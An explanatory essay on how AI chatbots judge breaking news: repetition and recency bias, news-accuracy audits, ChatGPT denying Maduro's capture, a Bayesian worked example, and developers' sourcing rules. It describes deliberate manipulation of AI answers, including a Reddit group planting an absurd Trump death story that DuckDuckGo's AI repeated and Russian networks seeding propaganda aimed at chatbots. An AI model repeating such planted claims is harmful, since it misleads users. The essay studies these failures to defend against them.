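Telling the models to ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough. Extra training worked better. Schuster and colleagues trained a small model to give the same answer whether or not a passage appeared twice, and told it to consider credibility. Together these steps cut the effect of repetition by up to 79.2%. Most models also rarely chose to reply that the question couldn't be answered, even though nothing in the unattributed versions showed which answer was right.

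These were open models that had to choose an answer without reasoning first. The chatbots of late 2026 may do better, but developers shouldn't assume so, because a search on breaking news brings up copies of the same story.

A system can also put too much weight on a recent date. *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* (2025) tests for this by having a model rank 100 passages by relevance, then rank them again with invented dates attached, the newest on the passage that came last. Since the passages haven't changed, any large change in the order comes from the dates. Preferring the newer page is often right on breaking news, but a page's information may be older than its date. A site that republishes yesterday's casualty figure this morning will look more current than the hospital's statement from last night.

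### How assistants do on real news

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports a study that the European Broadcasting Union ran with the BBC. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters put the same 30 news questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and their journalists assessed 2,709 answers. They found a significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was the most common problem, at 31%, while 20% of answers had significant problems with accuracy.

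Assistants did worst on stories that were still changing. Leaving sourcing aside, 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant problem, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The broadcasters have an interest in these results because assistants compete with them for readers. They also told the assistants to use a particular broadcaster where possible, which gave the assistants more ways to get a source wrong. But the BBC's part of the data allows a comparison over time, and its share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% to 37% within months.

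Newer systems did much better on a different test. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,100 multiple-choice questions from BBC reports over two weeks in February 2026 and asked them to six chatbots, typically within a day of publication. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, got 95.6% right, while GPT-5 got 85.0%.

Those scores are close to a best case. BBC reports are easy to find online, and scores fell by 16–17% on average when the chatbots had to answer in their own words. Scores fell further when the researchers added a subtle false detail to the question. Models that had scored 88–96% dropped to 19–70%, and the most easily misled one accepted the false detail 64% of the time.

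More than 70% of errors came from chatbots failing to find the right page. When they found it, they almost always answered correctly. Accuracy was lowest in Hindi, at 79% compared with 89–91% in the other languages. Chatbots answering in Hindi cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet, so the state of an English wiki page when the chatbot reads it matters a good deal to Hindi users.

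A third kind of audit uses only claims that are known to be false. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, found in *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) that ten leading chatbots repeated such claims 18% of the time in August 2024 and 35% a year later. Its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports a rate above 28% for 11 chatbots in January 2026. Both the claims and the chatbots changed between audits, so small differences mean little. Chatbots also do better in English. In a 2025 audit, Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues found that more than half of the responses in Russian and Chinese repeated a false claim or gave no answer (*AI Misinformation Monitor*, 2025).

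In July 2026, NewsGuard and the US broadcaster NPR asked six chatbots 30 questions about 15 false stories that Russia, China or Iran had spread. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time and failed less often than search engines. A search engine failed if the only relevant links on its first page repeated the falsehood. The short AI summaries above search results failed more often than the links below them.

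### Denying a real event

On January 3, 2026, US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. A little before nine that morning, *Wired* asked several chatbots why. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." Perplexity also denied the capture and suggested that the person asking had seen misinformation.

*Wired* called this expected behaviour, because the ChatGPT version it used had learned from text only up to September 2024. *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web* (2026), an article in the journalism review CJR, disagrees. CJR's researchers asked ChatGPT the same question two days later and got the correct answer, because the system searched the web. OpenAI had probably not retrained the model in two days, so the article attributes the earlier error to the software that decides when to search.

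More reports appeared online over the next two days, but any system that searched on the morning of ChatGPT's first answer could already have found the news. According to *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro. ChatGPT Disagrees*, a copy of the *Wired* report, Claude first replied that morning that it had no information about an invasion, then searched and summarized ten news sources.

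A model needs separate evidence for whether an event happened and whether photographs of it are real. EBU's *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated* explains that many widely shared pictures of the capture were fake, although the White House had confirmed the operation. A user could have had good reasons for doubt that day, but a model that concluded from the fake pictures that the capture hadn't happened would have been wrong.

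### Repeating a planted one

In June 2026, someone asked the search engine DuckDuckGo when Donald Trump had died of rabies, and its AI summary stated that he had. Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies* links the story to r/poisonai, a Reddit group with 45,000 subscribers that posts absurd falsehoods hoping AI systems will repeat them. A site called WKNA49 had also published a version of the story.

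DuckDuckGo's AI summary of the false Trump death story cited two pages, but one was the WKNA49 page and the other was an unrelated ABC News report, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644*. Checking whether each page contained the claim would have left only one source. DuckDuckGo said that people had "deliberately tricked" the tool, and fixed the answer. OECD's *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026) classes the case as data poisoning, but the citations suggest that the model got the claim from a live web search rather than from its training.

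Governments try to influence what AI systems say about politics. The Pravda network, a large group of websites, republishes pro-Kremlin stories, and many researchers suspect that these are partly intended for AI systems. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes NewsGuard's evidence that Russian propaganda networks systematically target chatbots. One planted story claimed that the leader of Moldova's parliament had compared Moldovans to a flock of sheep.

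Morgan Wack, a University of Zurich researcher interviewed by NPR, has found that AI tools are wrong more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. This is often the case in the first hours of a political event. After Russia shelled a Ukrainian monastery in June 2026 and Russian media blamed Ukraine, all six chatbots tested in mid-July rejected the false version, but fact-checks were available by then.

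### A worked example

Suppose a wiki page has just changed to state that an official has resigned. All the figures here are invented. Officials rarely resign, so before looking at the page, the chance that this one resigned today is 0.001. If she did, the page would include the news with probability 0.9. If she didn't, it would include the claim anyway with probability 0.001, because of a vandal or a mistake. Bayes' rule gives the chance that she resigned:

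(0.001 × 0.9) / (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.47

Although the page is very accurate, its report of a resignation is about as likely to be false as true, because real resignations are about as rare as false reports of them.

Now suppose the claim is still there a day later. Editors remove most false claims within a day, so the chance that a false one would appear and survive that long is lower, say 0.0001. Replacing the 0.001 at the end of the formula with this number raises the answer to 90%. The 24-hour rule for choosing revisions relies on this reasoning. Breaking-news flags and revert-risk scores are also useful here because they help a system estimate the false rate.

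Odds make the calculation easier to extend. The odds that the claim is true start at 1 to 999, and each independent piece of evidence multiplies them by how many times more likely that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. For the new edit, this factor is 0.9 / 0.001, or 900.

If a second, fully independent report has the same two rates, the odds go up by another factor of 900, and the chance that she resigned rises to 99.9%. But suppose the model finds ten news articles that all copied one agency report. If the agency reported the resignation, the other ten would appear whether or not it was true. They therefore multiply the odds by one, and the total stays at 900:

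| What the model has found | Odds multiplied by | Chance she resigned |
|---|---|---|
| One new report | 900 | 47% |
| Ten articles copied from that report | 900 | 47% |
| A second independent report | 810,000 | 99.9% |
| A wiki claim that has stood for a day | 9,000 | 90% |
| The same, but no announcement from her ministry | 450 | 31% |

A model that treated the ten copies as independent would arrive at odds of more than a trillion trillion to one. The models Schuster and colleagues tested made a mild version of this mistake.

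An article that repeats another outlet's report adds evidence if its publisher checked the report first. If an outlet phones the ministry before publishing, and would repeat a true report 80% of the time and a false one 40% of the time, its article doubles the odds that the report is true, raising the probability from 47% to 64%. Over Labor Day weekend in 2025, millions of people made or watched videos speculating that Trump had died or was seriously ill, according to PBS's *How Donald Trump's untimely and untrue death unfolded on social media*. The videos relied on each other as evidence. News photographers had pictures of him from the same period, and any one of those was stronger evidence than all the videos together.

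The last row of the table shows that silence can be evidence too, assuming the ministry would announce a real resignation within a day 95% of the time. Similarly, nearly every news organization in the world would report it if a US president died of rabies, so if only one obscure page has the news, the lack of other coverage is strong evidence against it.

Very surprising events need more evidence than ordinary ones, but a few independent reports can be enough. If the chance of foreign troops capturing a president on a given day were one in 100,000, one report of this quality would raise the probability that it had happened to only about 1%. Two independent reports would raise it to 89%, and three to 99.99%. ChatGPT's denial of Maduro's capture would have been a reasonable guess for a system with no access to the news, but it was unreasonable for one that could have searched.

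Nobody knows these rates for real pages, so a chatbot can't just apply Bayes' rule. Models also don't reliably follow the rule without being told to. In the experiments in *From Evidence to Belief* (2025), conflicting evidence often made no significant difference to a model's confidence. Only GPT-4o roughly followed the rule, and only with one way of measuring confidence.

### Four policies for the first day

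A developer still has to choose what a model should do by default.

One policy is to follow established news outlets, which publish corrections and employ people to check stories. The February 2026 audit suggests that a chatbot given the right news report rarely gets the answer wrong. Wikipedia's editors follow a similar policy. The policy is slow when a less respected outlet is right first, as the celebrity site TMZ was about Michael Jackson's death. It also fails when all the outlets repeat the same early error, and it offers little help in places that few outlets cover.

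Official records are better for events that consist of an official act, such as a resignation, a court ruling or a certified vote count. For anything else, they show only what an official claimed. A government that is a party to a conflict may be the least reliable source about it, as with the monastery. The models in *Whose Facts Win?* ranked government agencies above all other sources, which would be dangerous in a coup. Schuster and colleagues warn that interest groups can capture institutions, and that no ranking of sources is right in every context.

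A model can also present the dispute without ruling on it. *ConflictScore* (2026) includes a prompt that tells a model to hedge where documents differ, attribute claims to their sources and mention conflicting views. This suits a death toll, where a hospital and a ministry may both be counting honestly and still reach different totals. But if a model follows the prompt mechanically, anyone can create a dispute by publishing one false page. When NPR asked Meta AI about a fabricated story that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally, the chatbot attributed the story to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it, and gave no warning until the sixth paragraph.

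Finally, a model can decline to answer until the facts are clearer. Chatbots declined 31% of NewsGuard's questions in August 2024 and almost none a year later, according to beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*, which quotes NewsGuard's audit. NewsGuard considers this drop in refusals a key reason the rate of false answers rose from 18% to 35%.

Answering every question explains only part of the rise in the chatbots' rate of repeated falsehoods from 18% to 35%. Of all the questions in 2024, they answered 69% and repeated the falsehood in 18%, so about 26% of their answers were false. If the questions they declined were no harder than the others, answering everything would have raised the overall rate to 26%, not 35%. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) points to another change in the same year, when chatbots gained access to the live web, including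 its false pages.

Declining to answer is safer for accuracy, but users may take it as political bias. After a gunman shot at Trump in July 2024, Meta's assistant at first avoided the subject, and some Trump supporters accused the company of hiding it (Cercone and Swann, 2024, *Are Google, Meta AI hiding Trump information?*). Meta then let the assistant answer, and it told some users that the shooting hadn't happened, according to *Meta blames hallucinations after its AI said Trump rally shooting didn't happen*.

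A model can use different policies for different claims, since none of these works for all of them. It can check the official record for a resignation, give a range with times and sources for a death toll, and decline to name a suspect whom only anonymous accounts have named. In every case, it should search before denying a claim and state how recent its information is.

### What the developers' rules require

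In the objectivity section of its Model Spec, a long document of rules for its models, OpenAI asks for "fairly representing significant viewpoints from reliable sources without imposing an editorial stance", as TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* quotes the 2025 version. In August 2026, OpenAI pointed NPR to a line in the latest version instructing the assistant to focus on "evidence-based information from reliable sources" and emphasize the positions with the strongest scientific support.

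The 2025 version also said that models should not avoid topics in a way that could shut some viewpoints out of public life, according to *OpenAI pledges that its models won't censor viewpoints*. Users can override the objectivity rule, as *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* notes, so someone can ask for a one-sided essay.

These rules combine the first and third policies, which are to use reliable sources and to present the significant views found in them. They don't specify which sources are reliable, or how many reports make a view significant an hour after an explosion.

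Under the January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution, Claude should give balanced information on contested questions, prefer neutral wording to loaded wording, avoid false balance where the evidence is clear, and be sceptical of unreliable websites. Anthropic told NPR that it designed Claude to note when claims are disputed or when sources have a particular viewpoint. This is harder in practice, and in NPR's test, state-aligned sites appeared more often in answers where Claude failed to debunk a false story than in those where it succeeded.

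### Is Wikipedia's list of reliable sources slanted?

Both companies' rules depend on someone's judgment of reliability, and Wikipedia's is one of the most influential public judgments. The English edition keeps a list of sources that editors have repeatedly argued about, rated from "generally reliable" to "deprecated", which means that editors should normally not cite the source. The list shapes what articles contain, so it affects models trained on them even though developers strip out the footnotes.

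Critics, including Wikipedia's co-founder Larry Sanger, say the list favours the political left. They point out that it rates *The New York Times* and CNN as generally reliable but ranks the *New York Post*, the *Daily Mail* and Fox News's political coverage much lower. Yang and Colavizza provide some statistical support in *Polarization and reliability of news sources in Wikipedia* (2024). They matched millions of citations to ratings of each outlet's politics and found a moderate but systematic lean towards liberal outlets, even after accounting for the outlets' factual reliability.

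Defenders reply that editors rate outlets on their record of errors and corrections, not their politics, and that the list also deprecates left-wing sites such as Occupy Democrats. They add that equal ratings for both sides would be fair only if both sides were equally accurate. They are right about that, so counting the well-rated outlets on each side can't prove bias. The citation study is stronger evidence because it tried to adjust for accuracy, but the adjustment relied on another organization's reliability ratings, which could have their own slant.

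The dispute matters less than it may seem for the bare facts of an unfolding event. Outlets across the political spectrum reported Maduro's capture. If anything, political differences between outlets are useful, because two that share an outlook may also share sources and blind spots. When a conservative and a liberal outlet each confirm a resignation through their own reporters, their agreement is closer to the two independent reports in the table. Slant does more harm when outlets choose which events to cover and how to describe them.

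### Disputed facts and disputed words

Some disputes are about what happened, and others are about what to call it. If sources disagree about whether a finance minister has moved to the health ministry, more evidence can push the probability that the move happened close to zero or one. Whether the move was a demotion depends partly on how people rank the two jobs, so another hundred articles with the word "demoted" would show that the word is popular but wouldn't settle whether it is correct.

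Such questions are difficult for assistants. In their audit, the broadcasters asked whether Viktor Orbán, then Hungary's prime minister, was a dictator, and 40% of the answers had significant problems other than sourcing. When Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, it relied on a satirical radio segment and presented the jokes as fact. A better answer would have described the gesture, which is on video, and separately reported how Musk and his critics interpreted it.

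The two kinds of dispute can overlap, because a loaded phrase may contain a factual claim. In the Australian bushfires, "arrests for arson" was false for most of the people the police had dealt with. A model should check the factual claim against the evidence and attribute only the rest of the phrase. Neutral wording can also hide what happened, as "an incident" would if there were solid evidence that soldiers had shot prisoners. For the minister, "moved from finance to health" leaves nothing out, and the model can add that the opposition calls it a demotion.
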